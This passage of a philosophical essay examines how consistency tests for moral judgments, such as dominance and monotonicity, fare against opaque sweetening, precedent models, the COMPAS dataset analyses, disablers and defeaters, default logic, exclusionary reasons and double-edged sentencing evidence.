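| The café against saving the child | 525 | 100 | Yes |
| Saving the child against the café | 100 | 25 | Yes |

An option is permissible only if it passes every comparison, so you may go to the café or save the child, but you may not stand by. Under this rule, a fact that favours only one of the two options can keep the same weight in every comparison. Yu and colleagues call this further condition weight independence, and Kamm's case gives no reason to abandon it. The case does show that a tester should compare options in pairs, with their common features removed, rather than score each one in isolation and then compare the scores.

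### Prizes in closed boxes

Even then, it can be unclear what the two options have in common. Suppose you have no preference between a piano and a long holiday, and adding a dollar to either would not change that. Someone puts a voucher for each in two closed boxes, tossing a fair coin to decide which goes where, and then adds a dollar to the left box. You do not see how the coin lands. In 2010, Caspar Hare asked whether you should take the left box, a question now known as the problem of opaque sweetening.

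Each box gives you an even chance of the piano and an even chance of the holiday, but the left box adds a dollar to whichever you get. That seems a decisive reason to take it. But if the coin landed heads, the left box holds the piano and a dollar while the right holds the holiday, and you do not prefer the piano and a dollar to the holiday. If it landed tails, the left box holds the holiday and a dollar while the right holds the piano, and again you have no preference. So you know that you would not prefer the left box if you could see inside, however the coin landed.

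The two arguments use different lists of respects. To turn the right box into the left one, we first exchange its prizes, so that it holds the piano on heads and the holiday on tails, and then add a dollar in each case, which is an improvement. If the respects are your chances of each prize, the exchange changes nothing, and the left box dominates. If the respects are what you would get on heads and what you would get on tails, the exchange gives you a piano instead of a holiday on heads, and a holiday instead of a piano on tails. You have no preference between the two prizes, but you don't regard them as exactly equal either, because then an extra dollar would make you prefer whichever prize came with it.

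Hare thinks you should take the dollar. Miriam Schoenfield argues that when you are certain that neither option is better, you may choose either. From a purely practical standpoint, the case for the dollar seems stronger, because someone who takes the right box gives up a dollar and can name nothing they expect in return. But nobody in the dispute thinks you must take the *right* box, so the dispute doesn't threaten the weak form of dominance. A tester should be more hesitant to count indifference as a mistake here than in a case where both boxes are open and one holds everything in the other and more.

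### Decided cases as precedents

Dominance can also compare two cases. If a judge has found the reasons for one side sufficient, a later case with stronger reasons for that side and weaker reasons against it should have the same outcome. Lawyers call this reasoning *a fortiori*, Latin for "from the stronger". Both cases allow the same decisions, so the difficulty created by Horton's extra option does not arise.

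The philosopher John Horty turned this idea into what he called the result model of precedent. It describes a case by its factors, which are facts that favour one side or the other. Suppose a judge decided for one side in a case with the set P of factors for that side and the set C of factors against it. That decision binds every new case with sets P′ and C′ such that

P ⊆ P′ and C′ ⊆ C.

The new case has every factor that favored the winning side in the old case, and perhaps more, and no new factors against that side.

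van Woerkom (2025), in *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, a doctoral thesis, illustrates the model with decisions about bail. Strong ties to the community and a history of appearing for trial favour release, and a risk of reoffending counts against it. In the example, a judge released someone who had strong ties and posed no risk, but had no history of appearing. Suppose the same judge also refused bail to someone with a history of appearing who had no strong ties and did pose a risk.

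| Defendant | Strong ties | History of appearing | Risk of reoffending | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First precedent | Yes | No | No | Released |
| Second precedent | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Ana | Yes | Yes | No | Must be release |
| Ben | No | No | Yes | Must be refusal |
| Carla | Yes | Yes | Yes | Open |

Ana has every factor that favoured the person released, plus a history of appearing. Ben lacks the one factor that favoured the person refused. Carla has more in her favour than the person in the first precedent, but also a risk that was absent there, so neither decision binds the judge. Three factors allow eight combinations, and the two precedents settle four of them, including their own.

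If the judge refuses bail to Ana, the decisions conflict. The model does not show which was mistaken, and any defendant like Ana now has one precedent for release and another for refusal. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) proposes to settle such conflicts by the dates of the decisions and the rank of the courts. People who find a similar conflict among their own moral judgments have no higher court to consult, and have to reconsider one of the judgments.

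### Factors need fixed sides

The result model works only if each factor favours the same side in every case. Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor gave a counterexample in 1998, in which rain and heat are each a reason not to go jogging but together are a reason to go. If you once stayed at home because of the rain, the model would wrongly require you to stay at home on a day that is both rainy and hot.

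van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning: From Theory to Data*, measured how much this can matter. One of their datasets concerns a fictional benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital. If the spouse is an in-patient, the hospital must be less than 50 units away, and if the spouse is an out-patient, it must be at least 50 away. Distance therefore counts against the claim in one kind of case and for it in the other. In a version of the data with only the person's age and sex, the type of patient and the distance, about a third of the cases conflicted with some other case, although a single exact rule had generated every decision. When the researchers removed distance, type of patient and sex from the full dataset and adjusted the rule to match, every conflict disappeared.

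A yes-or-no factor can also hide differences in strength. The risk of reoffending may rest on one old conviction or on ten recent ones, and a model that records only "risk" treats the two alike. Trevor Bench-Capon raised this objection to versions of the model in which basic factors establish intermediate ones, which then support the decision. *Defending the Hierarchical Result Models of Precedential Constraint* (2025) replies that some of his examples treat the intermediate factor as a matter of degree, and that a version of the model that allows degrees can handle them. In that version, if youth and previous offences both point towards risk, and a 30-year-old with 5 previous offences counts as high risk, then a 24-year-old with 10 must too.

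### How often real data violate the constraint

van Woerkom and colleagues tested several datasets by counting the cases that conflict with no other case. They used two statistical methods to decide which way each factor counts, and where the methods gave different results, the table shows both.

| Data | Cases | Share without conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Whether US defendants reoffended | 5,873 | 8.1% |
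| The same, using only age and previous offences | 1,342 | 4.2% |
| The same ages and offences, with outcomes from a simple rule | 907 | 100% |
| Customers leaving a fictional phone company | 7,010 | 59.2% or 95.6% |
| University admissions, partly invented | 500 | 80.2% or 91.2% |
| Hypothetical mushrooms | 8,124 | 98.8% or 100% |
| Dutch tort law, every combination of factors | 1,024 | 98.6% |
| Fictional hospital-visit benefit, full version | 99,988 | 71.1% or 48.5% |

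The figure of 8.1% is based on whether defendants reoffended, so it does not mean that judges contradict themselves in nine cases out of ten. Nobody expects one defendant's behaviour to bind another's. The data were published by the news organisation ProPublica and concern COMPAS, a commercial program that assesses defendants' risk of reoffending. The measure is also severe, because a single unusual case can put thousands of others in conflict. A 49-year-old woman with no previous offences who reoffended conflicts with 2,296 people who did not, and a 23-year-old man with 11 previous offences who did not reoffend conflicts with 1,765 people who did. When the researchers replaced the real outcomes with the predictions of a simple rule based on age and previous offences, no conflicts remained.

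The results for the phone company depend heavily on the method used to decide which way the factors count. Changing that method raised the share of cases without conflict by 36 percentage points, even though the outcomes in the data stayed the same.

A second study, *A Case-Based-Reasoning Analysis of the COMPAS Dataset* (van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2024), tested the program's own assessments. It compared 11,671 sets of risk scores using each defendant's age, age at first arrest, sex, previous offences and partnership status. Depending on the score and the method, between 0% and 14% were free of conflict. These low figures were surprising because the developers describe the scores as largely weighted sums, which should satisfy the constraint. The researchers attribute the conflicts to ProPublica's data, which lack some of the information the program uses. Suppose a 30-year-old woman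 with one previous offence scores 5 for risk, and a 25-year-old woman with two previous offences scores 4. The scores seem to be the wrong way round, but both could be correct if the older woman has a much worse drug problem that the data omit. Because such information is missing, the violation rate is almost useless as evidence about the program.

The researchers had a nearly complete list of the inputs to another of the program's outputs, a recommended level of supervision from 1 to 4, which depends mainly on the risk scores. They found that 84% of the recommendations were free of conflict. When they replaced the raw risk scores with the simplified scores from 1 to 10 that the program also reports, the figure rose to 100%. This should have been impossible, because simplifying the scores may turn a small difference into a tie but should never reverse the order of two people, so every conflict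 in the raw scores should have remained. The researchers found that the dataset's simplified scores did not match the raw ones. One man's raw score of 0.14 had become a 7, while another's lower score of 0.11 had become an 8. Many studies had relied on the simplified scores, and the researchers knew of none that had noticed the error.

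## Considerations that switch off, weaken or exclude a reason

Many of the conflicts in the COMPAS data probably came from facts missing from the data. Such a fact may change how much the other facts count, without being a further reason for or against anything. Suppose Helen has promised to meet her friend, and her only reason not to go is that she is tired. She ought to go. Now suppose the friend got the promise by threatening to reveal a secret. Most people would then say that Helen no longer has to go, yet the threat does not seem to be a reason to stay at home in the way that her tiredness is.

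### The roles a fact can play

Dancy sorts morally relevant facts by their role. He calls a reason for an act a favourer and a reason against it a disfavourer. Facts with other roles matter through their effect on favourers and disfavourers.

An enabler makes another fact a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on weighing reasons gives sentience as a possible example. Perhaps we have reason to benefit beavers but not bacteria, because only beavers can feel. The benefits would not be reasons without the capacity to feel, though that capacity is not itself one of the benefits.

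A disabler prevents another fact from being a reason. The friend's threat disables Helen's promise. *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013), a seminar handout on Dancy's work, recounts a similar example. If you borrow a book, you normally have a reason to return it to the lender, but Dancy holds that you have no such reason if the lender stole it from a library.

Amplifiers and attenuators change a reason's weight without removing the reason. For example, someone's need is a reason to help them. That reason weighs more if you are the only person around, and less if they are to blame for their trouble.

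Invented numbers show how an attenuator differs from a reason against. Suppose the cyclist's injury counts 100 for stopping and Helen's promise counts 80 against, so she should stop. Then she learns that he fell because he was riding drunk, which reduces the weight of his need by 40%, to 60. Now she should walk on. A separate reason against stopping, with a weight of 40, would have had the same effect. But suppose there is no promise and the injury is a graze that counts only 20. If the drunkenness is an attenuator, the graze still counts 12, and Helen should stop. If it is a reason against with a weight of 40, the total is −20, and Helen should leave the cyclist even though helping would be no burden to her, which hardly anyone believes.

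One fact can both disable a reason for an act and count against that act. If keeping the promise would reward the friend for the threat, the threat disables the promise as a reason to go and is also a reason not to go.

Holists think that a feature's weight can change with its setting, and atomists deny this. According to the encyclopedia entry, the most widely endorsed argument for holism concerns special relationships. In one example, you can save either Christy or both Amelia and Bedelia. If Christy is your child, you may save her, and perhaps you must. Holists explain this by saying that the relationship amplifies your reason to save her, so that her life weighs at least as much for you as the other two. Some holists also think that a feature can count for one act and against another, as enjoyment does when it comes from humiliating people.

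### Rebutting and undercutting

The philosopher John Pollock drew a similar distinction about reasons for belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* defines a rebutting defeater as a reason to believe that the original conclusion is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the premises support the conclusion in this case.

Suppose a bystander tells Helen that the cyclist has broken his leg. If a doctor who has examined him says the leg is sound, that rebuts the bystander's report. If Helen instead learns that the bystander has not seen the cyclist, that undercuts the report. She loses her reason to think the leg is broken, but gains no reason to think it is sound.

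The encyclopedia entry treats Dancy's disablers as the practical counterpart of undercutting defeaters. But Pollock's defeaters concern what somebody is justified in believing, so they work only once the person has the information. The friend's threat, by contrast, would disable the promise even if Helen had forgotten the threat. When a tester adds the sentence "her friend threatened her" to a story, it changes both what is true in the story and what the reader knows about it.

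### Undercutting as loss of weight

Schroeder (2008) argues in *Holism, Weight, and Undercutting* that undercutting is an extreme case of attenuation. Suppose you see Tom Grabit leave a library, pull a book from under his shirt, cackle and run off. This is a good reason to believe that he stole the book. Many philosophers say that it is no reason to believe this if Tom has an identical twin. But concluding that Tom was the thief would be a worse mistake if he were one of three identical siblings than if he had one twin. The third sibling could not weaken the reason unless it still had some weight in the twin case. If each sibling is equally likely to be the person you saw, the probability that it was Tom is a half with two siblings and a third with three, and it approaches zero as more are added.

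Schroeder explains why people still say there is "no reason" when a reason's weight becomes very small. Nobody can consider every tiny point for and against an act, so we normally mention only reasons weighty enough to matter. When someone calls a fact a reason, we therefore take them to mean a fairly weighty one.

He also proposes that a reason's weight is the weight it is correct to give it in deliberation, and that an attenuator is a reason to give it less. The existence of a twin is a good reason to rely less on what you saw, even though it is no evidence that Tom is honest. This also explains how someone can undercut an undercutter. If Mrs Grabit tells you that the twin is in Thailand this week, you can rely on your eyes again, until you learn that she is a notorious liar.

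Promises fit this picture fairly well, because pressure comes in degrees. A friend might plead with Helen, sulk, threaten to end the friendship or threaten to hurt her, and each step seems to make the promise less binding. If Schroeder is right, a tester can treat the threat as weakening an existing reason and expect that a worse threat will never make the promise more binding.

### Horty's default logic

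Horty, in *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, gives a procedure for working out what a set of reasons supports. Its basic unit is the default, a rule of the form X → Y, which means that X normally supports Y. Some defaults have priority over others, and δ < δ′ means that δ′ is the stronger. The procedure also uses a set W of settled facts. A scenario S is a set of defaults on which someone might rely. To test a scenario, combine the facts in W with the conclusions of the defaults in S, and apply these definitions to each default δ:

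1. δ is excluded if the combined information implies Out(δ), a statement that δ is out of consideration.
2. δ is triggered if it is not excluded and the combined information implies its premise.
3. δ is conflicted if the combined information implies that its conclusion is false.
4. δ is defeated if a stronger triggered default has a contrary conclusion.
5. δ is binding if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated.

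A scenario is stable if it contains exactly the defaults that are binding in it. Horty adds a condition against circular support, since the default A → A would otherwise let someone conclude A with no other support. If a stable scenario meets this condition, a reasoner may accept whatever follows from the facts and the conclusions of its defaults.

Helen's case needs three defaults:

- δ₁: she promised → she goes.
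- δ₂: she is tired → she does not go.
- δ₃: her friend coerced the promise → Out(δ₁).

Let δ₂ < δ₁, since a promise is a stronger reason than tiredness. At first W contains the promise and the tiredness. In the scenario {δ₁}, both δ₁ and δ₂ are triggered, but δ₃ is not, because nothing implies coercion. The conclusion of δ₁ contradicts that of δ₂, so δ₂ is conflicted, and it is also defeated because δ₁ is stronger. Only δ₁ is binding, so the scenario is stable and Helen should go. The scenario {δ₂} is not stable, because δ₁ defeats δ₂ there too.

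Once W includes the coercion, {δ₁} is no longer stable, because δ₃ is triggered and binding but the scenario does not contain it. In the scenario {δ₂, δ₃}, the conclusion of δ₃ excludes δ₁, so δ₁ is not triggered and can't defeat anything. Both δ₂ and δ₃ are binding, so this scenario is stable, and the reasons now support staying at home.

The table adds the injured cyclist, with a default that is stronger than δ₁ and supports not going.

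| Facts | Conclusion about going |
|---|---|
| Promise | Go |
| Promise, tiredness | Go |
| Promise, injured cyclist | Do not go |
| Promise, coercion | None |
| Promise, coercion, tiredness | Do not go |

The fourth row shows that the coercion is not a reason against going. Nothing else supports staying at home, so the procedure gives no conclusion either way. The cyclist's injury, by contrast, is enough to support not going.

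Horty defines a reason as the premise of a triggered default. On this definition, the promise is still a reason when the cyclist is hurt, although a stronger reason defeats it. Once the friend's threat excludes the default, the promise is not a reason at all. Some philosophers draw this distinction less sharply. John McDowell holds that when virtue requires a person to refuse a third doughnut, its deliciousness stops being a reason to eat it. The encyclopedia entry on weighing reasons calls this odd, because the deliciousness would then not count at all even if the reasons to refuse were only slightly weightier.

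The definitions also allow one default to exclude an excluder. Suppose an object looks red, but you have taken a drug that makes everything look red. The drug excludes the default from "looks red" to "is red". If you have also taken an antidote, the antidote excludes the default about the drug, so you can again conclude that the object is red.

Horty's *Reasons as Defaults* (2007) treats exclusion as a loss of strength, so a default is excluded when its priority falls below a threshold. He now objects that any default weaker than an excluded one would then be excluded as well. Suppose a captain orders a soldier to advance, a major orders the soldier not to, and a colonel says to ignore the major. The captain's order still stands, although a captain ranks below a major. In other cases the weaker default should be excluded too. If an expert says that a mathematician is too unreliable to trust,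 you should not trust an even less reliable one.

Schroeder could reply that the colonel's order reduces the weight of the major's order to nothing, making it weaker than the captain's. The example therefore counts against a fixed ranking with a threshold, but it does not refute the idea that excluding a reason means removing all its weight.

It is also unclear how strong an excluder has to be. Nair and Horty (2014), in *The Logic of Reasons*, describe a disagreement about a case in which an unreliable person says that a more reliable one can't be trusted. Pollock held that an undercutter must be at least as strong as the reason it undercuts. Horty thinks a weaker one can succeed, because the two speakers are talking about different things. If Horty is right, a tester can't predict a disabler's effect from how important it seems by itself.

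A default that excludes itself causes a different problem. Suppose Helen promises to disregard this very promise. If the promise counts, she must disregard it, and if she disregards it, nothing is left to exclude it. Horty's procedure finds no stable scenario for such cases, while Pollock's theory covers them. But *Justification and Defeat* (Pollock 1994) describes other cases that both default logic and Pollock's earlier theory tended to get wrong.

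### Reasons not to act on a reason

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz described exclusionary reasons, which seem to work in another way. An exclusionary reason is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. In Raz's example, Colin is deciding whether to send his son to a private school that offers an excellent education but is expensive. Colin also worries that choosing it would undermine public education. However, he has promised his wife that he will consider only their son's interests when making decisions about the boy's schooling. Raz treats this promise as an exclusionary reason, so Colin should set aside the cost and the effect on public education, which leaves only the reasons for the private school.

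Colin's promise to his wife can, in effect, count for or against private schooling. If the private school were worse for the boy but close to Colin's office, the promise would exclude the convenience and so, in effect, count against the school. A tester who had labelled the promise a reason for private schooling, based on its effect in the original case, would then find a reversal.

On Raz's view, an exclusionary reason does not make the reasons it excludes lighter. The encyclopedia entry on weighing reasons illustrates this with a parent who promises to spend a bonus solely according to what is best for their daughter. The parent would greatly enjoy an espresso machine, and the daughter is already so happy that the money would do little for her. The parent's enjoyment is still a weighty reason to buy the machine, but the promise excludes acting on it. So the parent may have to spend the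 money on the daughter even though the balance of reasons strongly favours buying the machine. Raz regards this result as an advantage of his account, though several critics think it is a defect.

Daniel Whiting objects that exclusionary reasons are not genuine reasons, because nobody can respond to them as reasons require. You can refrain from buying the machine for a reason. But to respond to an exclusionary reason, you would have to refrain, for that reason, from making your enjoyment your motive for buying it, and Whiting denies that you can do this. Sophie Keeling replies that we judge beliefs as rational or irrational, so we must have the kind of control over them that such judgments require. She argues that we have the same kind of control over which reasons we act on. The reply should persuade people who accept that comparison, since few of us can choose at will either what to believe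 or what moves us to act.

Nair and Horty treat exclusionary reasons as ordinary undercutters, so the cost of the school stops being a reason for Colin at all. Raz takes a different view of what happens to the cost, but both accounts give the same verdict on what Colin should do, so verdicts alone can't show which account is right.

The same question arises about evidence. A pilot correctly calculates that the plane has enough fuel, then notices that at this altitude she has a 50% chance of hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that causes reasoning errors. The calculation still proves that there is enough fuel, but perhaps she should not rely on it.

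### What new information should leave in place

Moral conclusions are not monotonic in the logician's sense, but they may still obey weaker rules. Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor, in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics*, write α |~ β for "if α, normally β". The rule of cautious monotony is

if α |~ β and α |~ γ, then α ∧ β |~ γ.

We normally conclude from Helen's promise that her friend will be waiting at the café and that she ought to go. If we then learn that the friend is waiting, we should still conclude that she ought to go. Under a companion rule, Cut, confirming what we expected does not support new conclusions either. Together, the two rules mean that adding something we had already concluded leaves our conclusions the same.

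Cautious monotony fails if "normally" just means "with high probability". Suppose we accept a conclusion when it holds in at least 90% of cases. Out of 100 promises to meet, 80 are binding and the friend turns up, 10 are binding and the friend does not, and 10 are coerced and the friend turns up. The friend turns up in 90 cases, and 90 of the promises are binding, so we accept both conclusions. But the promise is binding in only 80 of the 90 cases in which the friend turns up, or 89%. If we learn that the friend has turned up, as we expected, we have to give up the conclusion that the promise is binding.

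Default logic does not always satisfy the rule either. Suppose Ann is normally at home on Sundays, and when she is at home or at the office, she is normally at the office. If we know only that it is Sunday, we conclude that she is at home, and therefore that she is at home or at the office. But if somebody tells us that she is at home or at the office, both defaults apply from the start. With no priority between them, there is a stable scenario for each, and we can no longer conclude that she is at home.

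Rational monotony is more demanding:

if α |~ γ, and α does not normally support ¬β, then α ∧ β |~ γ.

So new information may overturn a conclusion only if we had expected that information to be false. Suppose Helen's friend is wearing a green coat. Nothing about the promise led us to expect otherwise, so we should still conclude that Helen ought to go. But when somebody makes a promise, we normally assume that nobody forced them to, so the rule allows the threat to overturn the conclusion. If threats were too common for us to assume this, the rule would not let us conclude from the promise alone that Helen ought to go.

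In *What does a conditional knowledge base entail?*, Lehmann and Magidor argue that every reasonable method of drawing such conclusions satisfies rational monotony. They prove that a method that follows some more basic rules satisfies it exactly when we can rank every possible situation by how normal it is and base the method's conclusions on the most normal ones that fit the facts.

Such a ranking may not always exist. Suppose Helen's friend missed the meeting because he forgot, was ill or never meant to come. Forgetting is more normal than deceit, but we can't compare illness with either. The most normal explanations are forgetting and illness, so we conclude that he did not deceive her. We then learn that he did not forget. We had not concluded that he forgot, since he might have been ill, but now only illness and deceit remain, and neither is more normal than the other. We can no longer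 conclude that he did not deceive her, so rational monotony fails. We could keep the conclusion by ranking illness as equally normal as forgetting, but we would need a reason to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on defeasible reasoning lists the rule among those whose status is controversial.

### Whether disablers violate monotonicity

Defenders of monotonicity for verdicts can say that the friend's threat does not violate it. The threat reduced the weight of the promise from, say, 25 to 0, and was never itself a reason for going. Monotonicity allows the verdict on going to fall when the reason for going gets weaker. Horty's definition supports this defence, because under it an excluded default provides no reason.

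Critics can reply that testers add sentences to a story and can't be sure how each sentence will change the reasons in it. Suppose a tester wants to strengthen Helen's promise and adds, "Her friend made her swear to it three times." The tester expects readers to favor going at least as much as before. But a reader may take "made her" to mean that the friend forced her, and conclude that she is free to stay at home. The test would then record a violation of monotonicity even though the reader weighed the reasons well.

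Both sides are right because they are talking about different things. Suppose swearing three times adds 5 to the case for going, but the pressure reduces the weight of the promise from 25 to 0. In Lechler's terms, the direct contribution is 5 and the indirect one is −25, so the total change is −20. Monotonicity over reasons concerns only the direct contribution, but the tester observes the effect of the total change.

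Attributing every reversal to a disabler would make monotonicity too easy to defend, just as adding respects to the list at will would make dominance too easy to defend. But a claim about a disabler also has implications for other cases. Someone who says that the threat frees Helen to stay at home when she is tired must also say that it frees her when she has a fever, which is a stronger reason to stay at home. We can therefore test the claim by keeping the threat in the story and varying the other reasons.

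Atomists solve this more directly by writing the conditions into the reason. On their view, Helen's reason for going would have to be that she *freely* promised, not just that she promised. Because she promised under threat, she never had that reason. Likewise, your reason to return a book is that you borrowed it from its rightful owner. The full reason then counts the same way wherever it occurs, and no disablers are left to interfere with the test.

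*Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* sets out three of Dancy's arguments against this proposal and answers them. Dancy objects that atomists assume we can always combine a favourer with its enabler to make a larger favourer. The handout's reply is that they do not, because they deny that the promise and its being free were ever a separate favourer and enabler. Dancy also argues that the list of conditions would keep growing until the reason included nearly every fact about the act, which would make it useless for deciding what to do. The reply is that it is hard to think of more than three or four conditions for any of Dancy's examples. Finally, Dancy says that even if the list ends, nothing guarantees that it must. That may be so, but it shows only that reasons need not count the same way everywhere, and some still might.

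If the list of conditions is short, a tester can state them all in the story: Helen promised freely, she knew what she was agreeing to, and her friend has not released her. Readers then have less room to imagine a disabler when the tester adds something. If Dancy is right that the list may go on indefinitely, no story can be complete. Schroeder's account has a similar implication, because being sure that a reason has its full weight would require ruling out every possible attenuator. Default logic lets people use the short rule that promises normally bind without listing its exceptions, but the conclusion then remains open to revision whenever somebody adds a fact.

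## Features that count for an act in one setting and against it in another

A disabler removes a reason without replacing it. Some philosophers think that a change of setting can also turn a reason for an act into a reason against it. If so, a tester who strengthens a feature that usually counts for an act may be strengthening the case against the act.

### Pleasure in humiliating someone

Suppose Helen's friend passes the time at the café by doing a crossword. His enjoyment is a reason to carry on, and the more he enjoys it, the stronger the reason. Now suppose he instead enjoys humiliating the waiter. His enjoyment does not seem to make up for any of the waiter's distress, and most people would think his conduct worse if he enjoyed it more.

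Dancy holds that enjoyment counts for the act in the first kind of case and against it in the second. He makes a similar claim about lying, which normally counts against a remark but not in a game where lying is part of the fun. Tsu's *Reason Holism, Individuation and Embeddedness* gives an example in which the players are bluffing, and the fact that a remark is a lie becomes a reason to make it.

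Berker states a strong form of this holism. On this view, if a feature provides a reason for or against an act in one possible setting, it provides the opposite reason, or none, in some other possible setting. The thesis covers features that we can describe without moral words, such as causing pleasure.

Atomists reply that the friend's full reason for doing the crossword was that he would enjoy it innocently. His pleasure in humiliating the waiter is not innocent, so that reason is absent from the second case and has not switched from counting for an act to counting against one. The word "innocent" is hard to replace with a list of bad pleasures, because people can enjoy watching harm without malice, or enjoy destroying things when this hurts nobody.

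In his half of *Particularism and Moral Theory* (Cullity and Holton 2002), Cullity sets out three arguments for the atomist reading and rejects them all. According to one, a fact can be a reason only if it guarantees that there is a reason, and enjoyment does not guarantee this. Cullity replies by comparing reasons with explanations. Suppose birds damaged a vineyard but would have left it alone if the trees next to it had flowered before the harvest. If those trees never flower that early, nobody would explain the damage by their failure to flower. Likewise, a person would have no reason to do something enjoyable if the pleasure were malicious, but it does not follow that the absence of malice is part of their reason for doing a crossword.

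Joseph Raz argues that something must explain why enjoyment is a reason in one case and not in another, and that whatever matters to evaluating an act is one of the reasons for or against it. Cullity agrees that there must be an explanation. But malice can be a reason not to humiliate the waiter without its absence being a reason to do a crossword.

Roger Crisp looks for the real reasons among the features that virtue and vice words name. Doing what you enjoy is sometimes prudent and sometimes cruel, but prudence always counts for an act and cruelty always counts against it. Cullity objects that people go to the pub because they will enjoy it, not because going is prudent, and that a reason must be something that could move a rational person who knew the facts. An atomist can reply that the complete reason need not be what such a person would have in mind.

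The two sides can agree about when somebody has a reason and still disagree about how to state it. The wording determines which feature a tester increases. If the feature is *innocent* enjoyment, more of it always counts in favour of an act, but the tester must first make a moral judgment about which enjoyment is innocent. A tester who simply increases enjoyment can skip that judgment but has to work out which way the enjoyment counts in each setting.

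In *Contours of the Practical Landscape*, McNaughton and Rawling offer another reading, on which malicious pleasure counts both for and against an act. They compare torturing someone for fun with driving for fun, which pollutes the air others breathe. The sadist and the driver both benefit from their enjoyment, but the sadist enjoys the harm itself. Enjoying harm is bad, and this badness grows faster than the benefit. Suppose the harm counts 20 against each act and each unit of enjoyment counts 1 in favour, but each unit of enjoyment *in the harm* also counts 3 against. Each extra unit of enjoyment then makes the driving better by 1 and the torture worse by 2.

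| Units of enjoyment | Total for driving | Total for torture |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −15 | −30 |
| 10 | −10 | −40 |
| 30 | 10 | −80 |

The totals for torture fit the other two readings equally well. A holist can hold that each unit of the sadist's enjoyment counts 2 against the act. An atomist can hold that malicious enjoyment contributes nothing, but that hurting someone for fun is a separate objection, which grows by 2 with each unit of enjoyment. So a tester cannot tell from a falling verdict which reading is right. On all three readings, a tester who labelled enjoyment a reason in favour because of the driving case would wrongly mark the judge down in the torture case.

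A utilitarian who cares only about pleasure and pain rejects all three readings. On that view, the sadist's pleasure counts slightly in favour of the torture, though the victim's pain normally far outweighs it. A tester who treats that answer as a mistake in weighing is penalising the utilitarian for a moral belief.

### Mental disorder as evidence in court

A fact can also count both for and against an act in the same setting. In Moscow in midwinter, the cold is a reason to wear your coat. But if going without it would impress your hosts, the cold is also a reason not to wear it. McNaughton and Rawling use this example to show that even when a feature counts against an act, it may not have stopped counting in favour.

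Evidence of a mental disorder can count both for and against a defendant at sentencing. In *Penry v. Lynaugh* (1989), a Texas murder case, the defence had presented evidence of Penry's intellectual disability and of the abuse he suffered as a child. The US Supreme Court called this evidence a "two-edged sword" because it might lessen his blame for the killing while suggesting that he would be dangerous in future.

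The jury had to answer three questions before Penry could be sentenced to death: whether he had killed deliberately, whether he would probably be violent again, and whether the killing was an unreasonable response to any provocation. None of these questions covered how much he was to blame. A juror who thought his disability made him less deserving of death had nowhere to record that, and the same evidence made "yes" a more likely answer to the question about future violence. The court therefore sent the case back for a new sentence. In *Brewer v. Quarterman* (2007), the US Supreme Court found the same fault in another Texas trial.

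The evidence thus pointed in opposite directions on the scales of blame and danger, and the jury's questions covered only danger. A tester who asks "How severe should the sentence be?" combines the two scales, so neither a longer nor a shorter sentence is clearly a reversal.

Australian law partly settles whether a mental disorder counts for or against a heavier sentence. The National Judicial College of Australia's *Mental Condition*, a guide to sentencing, lists six ways in which a disorder may lead to a lighter or different sentence. For example, the disorder may reduce the offender's blame, make the offender a poor choice for deterring others, or make prison harder to bear. The guide also quotes Justice Brennan, who observed in 1978 that a disorder may seem to call for leniency on one view and severity on another. Ten years later, in *Veen v The Queen (No 2)*, the High Court of Australia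 held that an offender's danger to society cannot justify a heavier penalty than the offender would have received without the disorder. Under that rule, a disorder may lower the penalty or leave it the same but may not raise it, so the penalty satisfies the weak form of monotonicity by law.

Aspinwall, Brown and Tabery (2012), in *The double-edged sword*, gave 181 US state trial judges a hypothetical case, based on a real one, about a convicted man diagnosed with psychopathy. Some of the judges also read expert testimony that his psychopathy had a biological cause. Those judges rated the psychopathy as less aggravating than the others did, and their sentences averaged 12.83 years rather than 13.93. The testimony raised the share of judges who listed mitigating factors from 29.7% to 47.8%, although 86.7% of the judges listed aggravating ones.

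The biological testimony therefore reduced the average sentence by about 8%. Because every judge knew of the diagnosis, the comparison does not show whether psychopathy itself lengthened or shortened the sentence. The average could also have fallen even if the testimony led some judges to choose longer sentences.

Allen, Vold and colleagues (2019), in *Reconciling the opposing effects of neurobiological evidence on criminal sentencing judgments*, separated the two scales. They asked 330 US adults to sentence a man guilty of sexual assault to between 0 and 4 years in prison, followed by 0 to 4 years of compulsory hospital treatment. Some participants read that the man was healthy. Others read that he had an impulse control disorder diagnosed by psychologists, or a tumour in the part of the brain that controls impulses. Treatment had either succeeded or failed. The last column of the table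 adds the two averages.

| Description of the man | Prison (years) | Hospital (years) | Total (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 2.49 | 0.46 | 2.95 |
| Psychological disorder, therapy succeeded | 1.39 | 1.27 | 2.66 |
| Psychological disorder, therapy failed | 1.91 | 2.02 | 3.93 |
| Tumour, surgeons removed it | 0.69 | 1.39 | 2.08 |
| Tumour, inoperable | 1.21 | 2.59 | 3.80 |

Every disorder shortened the prison term and lengthened the hospital stay. The combined time went down if treatment had worked and up if it had failed. Whether the longer combined times would break the Australian rule depends on whether compulsory treatment is a penalty.

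The results do not fully support the usual explanation of the double-edged effect, that a brain disorder makes someone seem less responsible but more dangerous. Participants held the man with the tumour less responsible than the man with the psychological disorder, but they did not rate him as more dangerous. When treatment had failed, the danger ratings were almost the same, at 6.21 and 6.13 out of 7, and when it had succeeded, participants rated the man with the tumour as less dangerous. Allen and colleagues suggest that participants may have felt a greater duty to provide him with care. If so, a longer stay in hospital is not a harsher judgment, and a tester who treated it as one would score the responses in the wrong direction.

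### Particularism and the idea of a reason

In the cases so far, a tester could have looked in advance for the complication, whether malice, a bluffing game or a question about danger. Particularists think no finite list of such complications is complete. If they are right, nobody can be certain before seeing a case whether a feature will count for or against an act.

Berker argues that particularists cannot keep using the word "reason" given their other claims. They accept holism and deny that any finite formula leads from the reasons in a case to the verdict. Berker considers the meanings they might give the word and finds that each conflicts with one claim or the other.

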